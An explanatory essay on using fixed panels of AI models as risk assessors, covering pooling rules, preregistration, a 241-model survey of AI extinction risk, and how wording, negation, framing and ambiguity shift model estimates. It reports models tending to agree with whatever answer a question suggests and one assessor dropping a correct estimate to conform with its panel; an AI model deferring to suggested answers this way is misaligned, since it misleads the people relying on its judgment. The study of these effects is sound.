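# How question wording, resolution criteria and decomposition change the estimates of a fixed panel of AI assessors

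## What a fixed panel of AI assessors settles and what it leaves open

A risk estimate is a number for how likely some harm is or how large it would be, such as the chance that a ransomware attack on a hospital succeeds or how far melting ice sheets will have raised the sea by 2100. Often nobody can calculate this number from past cases, so those who need it ask experts. One established way to do this is the Delphi method, developed in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Experts separately write down their estimates and reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates.

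This is slow. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) puts a typical three-round study at three to four months, and tries the same procedure with large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) in place of the experts. Lorenz and Fritz could check the answers only where the truth was already known. They took three sets of cybersecurity tasks with published success rates for AI agents, hid one rate at a time and had the panel estimate it. Estimates from the two leading models they used correlated with the hidden rates at 0.91 to 0.98. That is a decent reason to take such panels seriously, although nobody can run the same check on the probability of a catastrophe, because its true value is unknown. Risk modellers have taken an interest nonetheless. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) listed simulated experts as an option beside human specialists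 and human forecasters, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used five simulated experts to fill in values in multi-step models of cyberattacks.

### From a question to a number

Here, an assessor is one AI model together with its settings and any persona the organisers assign to it, such as "you are a specialist in hospital networks". *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a forecaster by model version, prompt and available information, because the same model can answer differently under different instructions.

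The organisers write a prompt template, which is the fixed text around the question that gives the instructions, persona and answer format. They then insert the question text, which states what the assessors are to estimate. Lorenz and Fritz put the role, persona and answer format in a standing instruction and the quantity to estimate and the evidence in a second message, so they can reword the question without changing anything else. Software sends the combined prompt to every assessor. Because language models usually generate text partly at random, the same assessor may return 8% on one run and 12% on the next, so organisers often repeat the query and average the results.

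That leaves one answer per assessor, and a pooling rule turns these into a single pooled estimate. For answers $p_1, \dots, p_k$ the common rules are:

- the mean, $\frac{1}{k}(p_1 + \dots + p_k)$;
- the median, the middle answer once they stand in order (or the average of the middle two);
- the geometric mean of odds. Convert each answer to odds, $o_i = p_i/(1-p_i)$, take $\bar{o} = (o_1 \times \dots \times o_k)^{1/k}$, and convert back with $\bar{o}/(1+\bar{o})$.

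Suppose three assessors answer 2%, 10% and 30%. The mean is 14% and the median is 10%. The third rule uses the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are about 0.020, 0.111 and 0.429, and their geometric mean is about 0.099, which gives a pooled estimate of about 9%. If the lowest answer drops from 2% to 0.1%, the mean falls only to 13.4% and the median stays at 10%. The third rule's estimate falls to 3.5%, because a geometric mean responds to ratios and the lowest odds have shrunk by a factor of about 20.

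*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that averaging odds in this way is the same as averaging their logarithms, the log-odds. Which rule is right depends on how the answers came about. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), the geometric rule is exact for two reports that repeat the same evidence, and models that learned from much the same text may be close to that case. The organisers of a fixed panel, though, settle the models, the template and the pooling rule before anyone sees an answer, and this timing matters more than which rule they choose.

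Some questions are about the probability of an event A supposing that another event B has occurred. This conditional probability, written P(A|B), equals P(A and B) divided by P(B). Rearranging gives P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A|B), so someone can estimate the probability of a compound event one step at a time.

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability, meaning that a single probability distribution fits all of them (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026, *Dutch Books for Language Models*). Giving 51% to a statement and 51% to its denial is incoherent. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a person betting at those prices pays $1.02 for a pair of wagers certain to return $1. Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar mention that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly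 coherent but almost certainly wrong.

### What settling the panel in advance prevents

Without a fixed panel, someone who wants a low number can query twenty models under ten templates and publish the lowest result. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) examined this kind of selection in text annotation, where models label documents for social scientists. It found that a researcher choosing among 18 models and a handful of prompt paraphrases could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect behind them. Preregistration, which means publishing the procedure before the results are known, blocks such selection because readers can compare what the organisers did with what they promised.

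Preregistration protects a study because the data do not exist yet when the researcher commits to a procedure. This protection is weaker here than in a drug trial, because the researcher can privately try the procedure on a released model first. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, therefore propose committing to the procedure and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. In their tests, about 73% of the configurations that had produced a false result on one model failed to produce it on the next.

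The rehearsal problem is especially serious for question wording, because an author can try six phrasings on the same panel that will later answer in public, then register the one they prefer. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that researchers disclose the prompt variants they tried and abandoned, which would expose this kind of selection if they complied.

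### One question put to 241 models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, ran a large-scale exercise of this kind with a single question, taken word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The question was how likely respondents thought it was that "future AI advances" would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

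Kauk sent it to general-purpose models on OpenRouter, a commercial service that gives access to models from many developers. Each model had to return a probability, a 90% interval around it, the most likely of four primary causes, and a justification of at most 150 words. He ran every model five times at each of its reasoning settings, which control how much intermediate working it does before answering. The models had no web access and used the providers' default sampling. The 3,330 calls cost about $35. After exclusions, 241 models from 33 developers remained.

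At their default settings, the models gave a median of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%, and the middle 90% of them fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question ranged from 0% to 70%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23.0 for the researchers. Only a little of that gap arises because each model's figure is an average of five runs, while each researcher answered once. Based on Kauk's reliability figures, single runs would have a standard deviation of very roughly 6 points.

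Whether the models' estimates are more pessimistic than the researchers' depends on the pooling rule. The models' median is higher, at 10% against 5%, but their mean is lower, at 10.2% against 16.2%, because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. The geometric mean of odds is undefined for the researchers, since their answers included both 0% and 100%. The convention that Peng and colleagues adopt for such cases sets the pooled estimate at 50%, regardless of the other answers.

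The choice of models also affected the estimates, though less. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates: for a typical model, the figure rose from 7.0% at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. Newer models' estimates were closer together than older models' but no higher or lower on average. More reasoning widened the intervals but barely changed the best estimate. The models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of answers.

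Repeating the runs was worthwhile because averaging their answers made the results more reliable. Kauk measured reliability with an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in answers that comes from stable differences between models and settings rather than from chance differences between runs. It was 0.54 for a single run, meaning nearly half the variation was noise, and 0.85 for the mean of five runs.

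The agreement is harder to interpret. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, polls, experts, researchers, scholars or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the 10% is unlikely to be an independent judgment; it plausibly echoes what people have written, shaped by how developers trained the models to behave. Recall of the original survey cannot fully explain the 10%, since the researchers' published median for this question was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. But because the 241 models were trained on overlapping text, they provide far fewer than 241 independent opinions.

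Kauk used a single English prompt, which matters more here than the other limitations he lists. He had run a pilot with an earlier version of the prompt but did not analyse that pilot. He leaves variation in wording, language and context to future work.

### Why agreement does not carry over to other wordings

It is tempting to read the narrow range as a sign that the 10% is robust. It is robust to swapping one model for another, on this question, in this prompt. To see why it goes no further, write the answer of assessor $i$ to wording $w$ on run $r$, in log-odds, as

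$$y_{iwr} = \mu + a_i + b_w + c_{iw} + e_{iwr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the general level, $a_i$ is the assessor's own tendency to go high or low, $b_w$ is the effect of the wording that all assessors share, $c_{iw}$ is any additional effect of the wording on this assessor, and $e_{iwr}$ is random variation. Averaging over runs shrinks $e$, and pooling over many assessors largely cancels $a$ and $c$. Neither reduces $b_w$, which remains at full size in the pooled estimate. The spread between assessors doesn't reveal $b_w$ either, because it is the same for all of them. With only one wording, $b_w$ can't be separated from $\mu$, however many assessors are used.

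Perhaps $b_w$ is tiny. Models that have in some sense settled on 10% would give that estimate however the question was worded, but models that have only learned what kind of number tends to follow that particular sentence might give a different number if the wording changed. Kauk's data are consistent with both explanations.

Results from other tasks suggest that it isn't safe to assume wording has only a small effect. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, had three models pick the top 20 genes from a fixed table of statistics, ten times per prompt. Each model's picks were almost identical from run to run. Riasat then compared the picks from two versions of the prompt that differed slightly in emphasis. On a scale from 0 (no genes in common) to 1 (the same set), the overlap was 1.00 for one model, 0.74 for another and 0.08 for the third. The two versions stressed different statistics,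 so part of the difference may be a reasonable response to different instructions, but the stability of the repeated runs did not predict it. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tried to keep the meaning constant. Rearranging the clauses of a prompt shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other phrasings, while swapping in synonyms made a difference of about 3 points, which could have been chance. These are labelling and selection tasks, so the effects may not be the same size for probabilities of catastrophe.

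### Three ways to change a question

With the models, the template and the pooling rule all settled, the author of the question text still has a good deal of freedom.

The mildest change to test with a fixed panel is rewording. If "what probability do you put on" becomes "how likely is it that", the assessors are still directly estimating the same event, and the same outcomes would count as a yes. A coherent assessor that understood both versions would give the same number, so if the pooled estimate changes by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the change.

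Changing the resolution criteria, however, changes the event itself, even when the edit is only a few words. These criteria are the stated conditions, date and source that decide whether an event counts as having happened. The survey behind Kauk's question gave other researchers two different versions of it. One added the words "within the next 100 years", so extinction in the year 2300 would not count. The other replaced "future AI advances" with human inability to control future advanced AI systems, which excludes extinction caused by an AI that faithfully obeys a murderous owner.

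Both edits only narrow the set of futures that count, so a coherent person could not give either version a higher probability than the original. The version with the deadline had the same median as the original, 5%, and a lower mean, 14.4% against 16.2%. But the version about loss of control had a higher median than the original, 10%, and a higher mean, 19.4%. Different people answered each version, so the respondents may each have been coherent, but the result is a reason not to assume that a narrower question will get a lower estimate.

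Decomposition estimates the probability of the same event in steps. The author might ask how likely it is that someone builds AI far more capable than people, then how likely extinction or disempowerment is if that happens, and multiply the two answers. If the event cannot happen without the first step, the product is the event's probability, and a coherent assessor would give the same figure when asked directly. If the two figures differ, the assessor's answers are inconsistent, but the difference does not show which figure is more accurate.

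These cases differ in whether the edit changes the event being estimated. It does if any possible future would count as yes under one version of the question and no under the other, however small the edit. Deleting the words about disempowerment to shorten the sentence changes the event, because a future in which people survive but permanently lose all say over their lives goes from yes to no. An incomplete split also changes it. A chain of steps that runs only through loss of control leaves out deliberate destruction by people using AI, so multiplying its probabilities gives an estimate for a narrower event than the original question described. This test requires a reasonably definite event, since two careful readers could disagree about which futures are "similarly permanent and severe" even if the wording stays the same.

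Changing a question can also be a legitimate improvement. A deadline and a named source allow the forecast to be scored later, and splitting an event into steps may lead the assessors to consider something they would otherwise have skipped. So a drop in the pooled estimate from 10% to 4% after an edit is not by itself a sign of manipulation. The edit may have excluded scenarios that the author had good reason to exclude, cleared up a misreading, or swayed the assessors through its phrasing, and it is impossible to tell which from the two estimates alone. Suspicion would require evidence that the author saw the 10%, wanted a lower estimate, and kept editing until the panel produced one.

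## Rewording a question without changing the event

Two questions have the same truth conditions when exactly the same possible futures count as a yes for both. If a panel's estimates for two such questions differ by more than chance can explain, the difference is due to wording alone.

The idea also applies to negation. Humans are alive at the end of 2100 if and only if they have not gone extinct by then, so a coherent assessor's answers to a survival question and an extinction question add up to 100%. If they don't, the wording effect is the difference between $p(E)$, the answer for the event, and $1 - p(\text{not } E)$, the probability of the event implied by the answer for its negation.

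The author of a question can reword it in this sense in four ways:

- change the answer format, for instance by asking for "1 in X" instead of a percentage;
- ask for the negation, such as survival instead of extinction;
- describe the same facts as a gain or a loss, as when the background information gives a safeguard's success rate of 90% or its failure rate of 10%;
- paraphrase, with synonyms, a new word order or a new sentence structure.

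An author can also add material, such as an irrelevant remark or a list of possible causes, without changing the event, but that goes beyond rewording.

The answer format is part of the prompt template. If organisers register a template that requires a percentage, question writers cannot change that format later, unless they put "what are the odds" or a comparison with lightning strikes in the question text. Question writers can still use negation, describe outcomes as gains or losses, and paraphrase.

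### Percentages and odds

The most striking effect of wording on extinction estimates was found in people. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) and specialists in fields such as nuclear weapons, biology and AI. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median specialist put human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

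The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. In its full report, their median estimates were 5% for extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Neither figure looks unusual, since both fall between those of the superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and the specialists (6% and 3%).

In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten probabilities written as odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. These are 750,000 and 600,000 times smaller than the first answers.

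The drop may have come from the odds format, the examples, or the fact that respondents had already answered once, and the survey data cannot separate their effects. People who answer in percentages tend to think in whole numbers, so someone who considers extinction possible but very unlikely may write 1% because no smaller number comes to mind. Odds written as "1 in X" have no such lower limit. But the examples changed at the same time, and a list that runs down to 1 in 10 million makes tiny probabilities look ordinary.

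A reader who commented on the institute's announcement suggested a way to separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the odds format. One group would see the rare examples as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%, and another would see odds with everyday examples, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident. If the first group still gave very small percentages, the examples would be the main reason for the low estimates.

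The survey also does not establish which median is closer to the truth. The superforecasters' 1% is far closer to 5% than to 1 in 15 million, but this only weakly supports the higher number, because the superforecasters had not answered in odds either.

One Forecasting Research Institute employee, replying to readers in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's own participants would probably have changed their estimates less than the public did, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. The employee added that the size of the effect had surprised the team. Another commenter accepted this but pointed out that if the odds format lowered superforecasters' estimates by only three orders of magnitude, it would still transform the risk estimate. The institute had tried the odds version only on the public, so the employee's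 view is an informed guess.

Language models may or may not show this effect. They convert easily between percentages and odds, which should keep their estimates consistent. But they learned from human text, where "one in a million" usually describes lotteries and freak accidents while percentages describe elections and rain, so the format could affect their estimates. *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?* (2026) describes a related test with 1,235 opinion questions and five reworded answer scales for each, but the models choose an option from a scale and do not state a probability.

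The format fixed in the template may still be the wrong one, and any bias it introduces will affect every estimate the panel produces.

### Asking for the event or its negation

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether negating a question changes how 14 models grade text. Each model judged every item twice, once under a question such as "Is this response toxic?" and once under "Is this response non-toxic?". A model that answered yes to both versions, or no to both, contradicted itself. The items were 1,000 answers checked for truthfulness, 1,000 texts checked for toxicity, 1,000 sentences checked for grammar, and 300 responses checked for whether they helped a user with something prohibited.

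Every model contradicted itself on some items. Averaged over the four tasks, the rate ran from 5.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 66% for the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models. Answering at random would produce a rate of 50%, so the smallest models were failing at the task, and their results reveal little about a panel of leading models. The largest models from Meta and from Alibaba's Qwen series contradicted themselves on 7% to 8% of items, and GPT-5 on 5.8%.

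Size did not guarantee consistency on any particular question, though. A mid-sized Qwen model contradicted itself on 4% of the grammar items and 71% of the toxicity items. An organiser who had found that model reliable on grammar would have learned nothing useful about its reliability on toxicity.

The effect of negating a question is easy to confuse with a model's tendency to say "yes" or to agree with whoever is asking. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses prompts that can separate these effects. A neutral prompt asks whether a contract clause is "Valid" or "Void". Other prompts ask whether the clause is valid, whether the model agrees that it is, and whether the model disagrees. When asked whether it disagrees, a model that goes along with the suggested answer, "valid", has to say "no", so a tendency to say "yes" and a tendency to agree produce opposite answers.

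Wording that seeks agreement does seem to affect models' answers. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) tested open and commercial models on yes/no questions reworded with synonyms, antonyms, or mild or strong expressions that seek agreement. Many of the models said yes more often when the question sought agreement, and they were especially inconsistent when an antonym reversed the question. Some of these tendencies were already present in models trained only to predict text, and the further training that turns such models into assistants did not fully remove them.

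A question can also hint at an answer by naming it. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) wrote 54,756 questions about 756 cases in law, medicine, finance and simulated robotics. They ran the text questions on nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Questions about the same case named either the correct answer or a wrong one, in plain or negated form.

The models answered 52% to 61% of the yes/no questions correctly on average, but no model got every version right for even one case. Each case had more than 50 yes/no versions, and one wrong answer counted as failure, so this second result sounds worse than it is. The averages are also barely above the 50% a model would score by always saying yes, so the models were struggling with the task even apart from any effect of wording.

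On multiple-choice questions that suggested an answer without arguing for it, the smaller of two Mistral models was right 88% of the time when the suggested answer was correct and 28% of the time when it was wrong. For the largest LLaMA model tested, the figures were 67% and 61%. So the effect can be much greater in a small model than in a larger one.

All of these experiments recorded labels rather than probabilities, except the robotics part of *Framing QA*, which recorded how much of a task a simulated robot completed.

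If assessors did give probabilities, comparing their answers for an event and its negation would expose some biases and miss others. Suppose an assessor's settled view is a 10% chance of extinction, but it adds three points to whichever event the question names. It gives 13% for extinction and 93% for survival. The total of 106% reveals the bias, and averaging the 13% with the 7% implied by the survival answer recovers the 10%. If the assessor instead pulls every answer towards 50%, it might give 20% for extinction and 80% for survival. These add up to 100%, so the comparison doesn't reveal the bias, even though both answers are ten points from the assessor's settled view.

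### Describing the same facts as gains or losses

In a classic gain and loss experiment, one group hears that a treatment has a 60% chance of success and another hears that it has a 40% chance of not succeeding. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, ran a large version on seven models. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes in which someone must decide whether to take a consequential step. They gave each scenario four probabilities of a good outcome (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and described each probability in three ways (neutral, gain and loss), for a total of 2,880 prompts. The models recommended yes, no or uncertain, and scored the risk of the step from 1 to 5.

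The recommendation differed between the gain and loss descriptions in 32.4% of cases. Reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.6%, and nearly all the changes were into or out of "uncertain". In 1,301 of the 2,153 changes, the model went from uncertain under the gain description to no under the loss description, and in another 681 it went from yes to uncertain. In all of these, which make up 92% of the changes, the loss description made the model less favourable to going ahead.

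The risk scores rose by 0.285 points on average under the loss description. The rise was largest, at 0.535 points, when the chance of success was 20%, and smallest, at 0.109, when it was 80%.

Chance variation cannot explain this. In a follow-up with three of the models and prompts rewritten in a conversational style, runs disagreed 34% of the time when the descriptions differed, compared with 7% when the same description was repeated. Stating both probabilities in every prompt (60% success, 40% failure) cut disagreement between descriptions to 6.7%, about the level of ordinary noise, and nearly eliminated the rise in risk scores. Telling the models to work out the missing probability themselves helped much less, leaving disagreement at 23%.

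These results are choices and scores from models that were given the relevant probability, whereas a forecasting panel must produce the probability itself. The result is still relevant to such a panel when the question text includes evidence. For example, saying that a monitoring system caught 80% of attempted attacks gives assessors the same information as saying that it missed 20%. Zhang and colleagues' result is a reason to expect that an assessor might give a different probability of a successful attack depending on which wording it sees, and this would be a natural thing to test.

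### Paraphrase

Ordinary rephrasing seems to have a milder effect. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, took 200 opinion questions, added five paraphrases of each, and had five models answer yes, no or neither. They set the models' randomness to its minimum so that differences between answers would mostly reflect the wording. For the three most stable models, about 90% of answers matched the model's most common answer to the same set of paraphrases.

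A 90% match rate is less impressive when a model answers yes to almost everything. If it answers yes 90% of the time regardless of the question, two of its answers will match 82% of the time by chance. Alhetelah and Ahmad therefore also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when answers match no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always match. Kappa was between 0.64 and 0.67 for the three stable models and about 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 3 70B. All five models are now old, and the answers are labels about opinions.

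Some of the instability may not be a fault, because the paraphrases don't always preserve the original meaning, as a pure wording effect requires. One original question asks whether higher education should be free for students. One of its paraphrases asks whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden". A person could think free tuition would be fair and still oppose it, or count rent as part of the financial burden. One of the two researchers checked the paraphrases and corrected about 7% of them, but this one stayed in.

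Language models often write the paraphrases for such experiments, and they can accidentally change the question. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, rephrased an incomplete survey question. Given only the question, it misunderstood the intended meaning and wrote five versions that did not fit the original answer options. When it also had the options, all five versions were usable. For a risk question, the resolution criteria play the role of the answer options. A model asked for ten paraphrases of "AI causes a catastrophe" without the criteria may well describe several different events.

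### What a flipped label implies about a probability

These experiments recorded labels, choices and scores, so they provide only indirect evidence of how rewording affects a pooled probability. GPT-5's 5.8% contradiction rate does not imply that negation would hardly change its forecasts.

The rate at which rewording flips yes/no answers doesn't measure how far it moves a model's probabilities. If a model answers yes whenever its internal probability is above 50%, a trivial shift from 48% to 52% flips the answer, while a shift from 1% to 10% leaves it at no, even though the event now looks ten times as likely. Estimates of catastrophe are usually low, so even a large wording effect could leave every yes/no answer unchanged. A high rate of flips could equally come from tiny shifts on many borderline items.

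The experiments show that current models respond to differences in wording that carry no information, often by more than chance would explain. They leave open how much these differences change a probability estimate.

### Why pooling does not cancel a shared shift

Pooling cannot remove a wording effect that all the assessors share. If a change in wording raises every answer by $d$, it also raises the mean and the median by $d$, however many assessors there are.

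For low probabilities it is more realistic to assume that a rewording multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, because adding three points to a 0.1% estimate changes it far more than adding them to a 30% estimate. If the new wording doubles the odds given by the three assessors in the earlier panel, their answers rise from 2%, 10% and 30% to 3.9%, 18.2% and 46.2%.

| Pooling rule | Original wording | Odds doubled |
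|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14.0% | 22.8% |
| Median | 10.0% | 18.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.0% | 16.5% |

The rules disagree about the level, but all three pass the shift on. With the geometric mean of odds, the pooled odds exactly double.

Real assessors will not all move by the same amount. Let a single assessor's shift, across the many wordings an author might choose, have an average of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and let the shifts of any two assessors have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the shift in the mean of $k$ assessors is then

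$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Adding assessors shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first. If rewording typically moves one assessor by 4 percentage points and the assessors move independently ($\rho = 0$), the typical shift in the mean is 1.3 points with ten assessors and 0.3 points with 241, the number in Kauk's survey. With the same 4-point movement and $\rho = 0.5$, the shift is 3.0 points with ten assessors and 2.8 with 241, and adding more cannot bring it below 2.8.

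A large panel can make a shared wording effect harder to notice. The standard deviation among Kauk's models was 4.6 percentage points, so the usual formula for the standard error of a mean, which treats the models as independent, gives $4.6/\sqrt{241}$, or about 0.3 points. A range of two standard errors, 10.2% plus or minus 0.6 points, would describe how much the mean might change with another draw of similar models. A shared wording effect of three points would lie far outside that range.

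### How far models move together

The answer therefore depends on $\rho$, which none of these experiments estimated. They do provide some evidence about whether different models' estimates shift in the same direction.

Switching from a gain to a loss description seems to shift models substantially in the same direction. All seven models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which came from four developers, gave higher average risk scores under the loss description. The strength of the reaction varied widely, with recommendations changing in 22% of cases for the least sensitive model and 63% for the most sensitive. Pooling the models would average out these differences but keep the shared rise.

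Pooling looks more useful for negation. In the tests by Hwang and colleagues, LLaMA models leaned towards yes, OpenAI's models leaned towards no, and the Qwen models were split. Some of these leanings would cancel on a panel that mixed the families, but they would remain on a panel drawn from a single developer. This is an argument for variety among developers, which the number of models does not measure.

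The cancellation would probably still be incomplete. After allowing for each model's own leaning, Hwang and colleagues found that questions about toxicity and grammar drew extra yes answers on average, while questions about truthfulness and prohibited help drew extra noes. Something in the questions themselves shifted the answers of models from different developers the same way. One reason may be that developers train their models on much of the same text, since Takayama and colleagues found that some of these tendencies exist before assistant training.

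Agreement rates between models are a poor substitute for this evidence. In Alhetelah and Ahmad's data, GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 3 70B gave the same answer 93% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the other models only 33% to 48% of the time. But two models that usually agree can still change their answers on different paraphrases, and two that rarely agree can both become more pessimistic after the same edit. Finding out whether models respond to rewording in the same way requires comparing how each model's answers change from one wording to the next.

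Nobody appears to have published that comparison for AI risk. The survey of college graduates used two question formats for extinction caused by AI, but its respondents were people, and Kauk tested models with only one wording. A second, equivalent wording would be easy to add to his survey and would give a first estimate of how much of the 10% is due to the wording he used.

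## Ambiguous questions that panelists read in different ways

A wording effect presupposes that all assessors are answering the same question, which is sometimes not the case. A question is ambiguous when a careful reader could take it to ask for either of two quantities. If some assessors estimate one and the rest estimate the other, the pooled estimate mixes answers to two questions.

Suppose the question is "How likely is a ransomware attack on a hospital next year?" An assessor who takes this to mean any hospital in the world should answer close to 100%, because such attacks happen every year. An assessor who takes it to mean one particular hospital might answer 3%. If three of five assessors answer 99% and two answer 3%, the mean is 60.6%, which is not a sensible estimate under either reading. The median is 99%, which is a sensible estimate under the first reading. But if one of the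 three switches to the second reading, the median drops to 3%, even though no assessor's beliefs about ransomware have changed.

Ambiguity also needs a different remedy, because averaging over two readings only produces another mixture. The question's author has to decide which quantity is wanted and state it. Averaging is reasonable when two equivalent wordings produce different answers, since both sets of answers estimate the same quantity.

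Ambiguity can be easier to notice than a wording effect shared by all the assessors, because different readings of the question may split the answers into two clusters. The answers won't split this way if all the assessors read the question in the same unintended way.

### Two panels and a ransom

Lorenz and Fritz ran into this problem when they used AI assessors to repeat a study of ransomware. In the original study, nine cybersecurity experts estimated ten quantities, such as the number of criminal groups and the size of the ransom, for the ransomware model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The experts received a baseline figure for a world without AI help and estimated how that figure would change if the criminals had an AI of a given ability. The study used five levels of ability, or tiers, each defined by the hardest security task the AI could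 solve.

Lorenz and Fritz asked two panels of five assessors to estimate the same quantities. One panel ran entirely on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and the other on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025. Within a panel, the assessors differed only in their personas: a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

The panels completed two Delphi rounds, with a language model in place of the human facilitator. This mediator summarised the first-round estimates and written rationales without recommending a value.

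The ambiguous question was about the mean ransom across all successful attacks. The worksheet gave baseline figures of 30% for the share of victims who pay and $550,000 for their average payment. Read literally, the question includes the 70% of attacks that bring in nothing, so the baseline would be 0.30 × $550,000, or $165,000. But Lorenz and Fritz regard the average payment among victims who pay as the intended quantity, and the human panel had answered on that basis.

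In each panel, four of the five assessors started from $165,000 and the network defender started from $550,000. Lorenz and Fritz then reran the question, stating that the ransom was conditional on payment, and all ten assessors started within 6% of $550,000.

| First-round median | Easiest tier | Hardest tier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, original wording | $180,000 | $220,000 |
| GPT-5.1, condition stated | $575,000 | $700,000 |
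| Opus 4.1, original wording | $175,000 | $575,000 |
| Opus 4.1, condition stated | $575,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Human experts | $550,000 | $750,000 |

The clarification more than tripled both panels' medians at the easiest tier. It also more than tripled the GPT-5.1 panel's median at the hardest tier, bringing it close to the human experts' estimates.

At the hardest tier, the Opus panel's original answer of $575,000 was not far from the human median of $750,000, so anyone who checked only that tier could easily have missed the problem. Most of the panel had started from less than a third of the intended baseline but then raised it more steeply than the humans did, and the two differences partly cancelled out. After the baseline was corrected, the steep increase put the panel's median a third above the human one, with two assessors at $1.4 million. Lorenz and Fritz attribute this remaining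 gap to Opus expecting AI to help extortionists more than the humans expected, and the assessors' explanations support this.

### Checking that the question was the problem

These medians alone don't rule out an ordinary wording effect, in which the assessors understood the question the same way both times and the new phrasing pushed their answers up. The individual answers, however, make that explanation unlikely.

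The new phrasing had little effect on the two network defenders, which had used the intended reading from the start. Their estimates barely changed at the easiest tier, from $560,000 to $550,000 on GPT-5.1 and from $575,000 to $565,000 on Opus. At the hardest tier they rose by 13% and 9%.

The other eight assessors' answers changed a great deal, but each assessor's two answers are consistent if the original was the mean over all attacks and the later one was the mean over paying victims. In that case, dividing the first by the second should give the share of victims the assessor expected to pay. At the easiest tier, this gives 30% to 33% for all eight, close to the worksheet's payment rate of 30%. At the hardest tier, it gives 29% to 36% for the GPT-5.1 assessors and 39% to 45% for the Opus ones, which would make sense if Opus expected AI to help criminals persuade more victims to pay. Each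 figure comes from a single run, so the small differences mean little, but there is no reason to expect an ordinary wording effect to produce ratios so close to the payment rate.

Panelists can also disagree widely when they all seem to have understood the question. One question in the same study was how many criminal groups would carry out this type of attack, from a baseline of 10. At the hardest tier, the final medians were 27 for GPT-5.1, 30 for the human experts and 175 for Opus. Both AI panels cited the same limits on growth, including law enforcement and a saturated market. But the GPT-5.1 assessors described the AI as a skilled assistant to existing criminals, while the Opus assessors predicted that it would let people with fewer technical skills take part. This looks like a disagreement about what would happen, so clarifying the question should not resolve it.

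### How discussion hid the misreading

Discussion made the problem of ambiguity worse in the Opus panel, even though comparing notes gives panelists a chance to discover that they are estimating different things.

After the first round, the mediator reported that ransom estimates at the easiest tier ran from $170,000 to $575,000 with a mean of $254,000, and that one expert's estimates were notably higher. The mediator didn't mention that this expert was estimating a different quantity. The Opus network defender, the only member of its panel to read the question as intended, then cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, saying it had been "an outlier on the high side" and should come down. The new figure was half the average payment and well above the mean over all attacks, so it was a poor answer under either reading.

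Its counterpart on GPT-5.1 kept its estimate and correctly wrote that the others were probably mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

The revision did not damage the Opus median, because most assessors had already started from $165,000. If the other four assessors had kept their estimates, the mean would have fallen from $254,000 to $194,000. The loss of evidence was more serious. In the first round, one estimate was more than three times as large as any other, which might have prompted an organiser to investigate, but in the second round it looked like a mild difference of opinion.

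Discussion had a similar effect across the ransomware study. The average difference per task between assessors with different personas on the same model fell from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5. The difference between the two models hardly changed, from 4.8 points to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, instead of the final spread.

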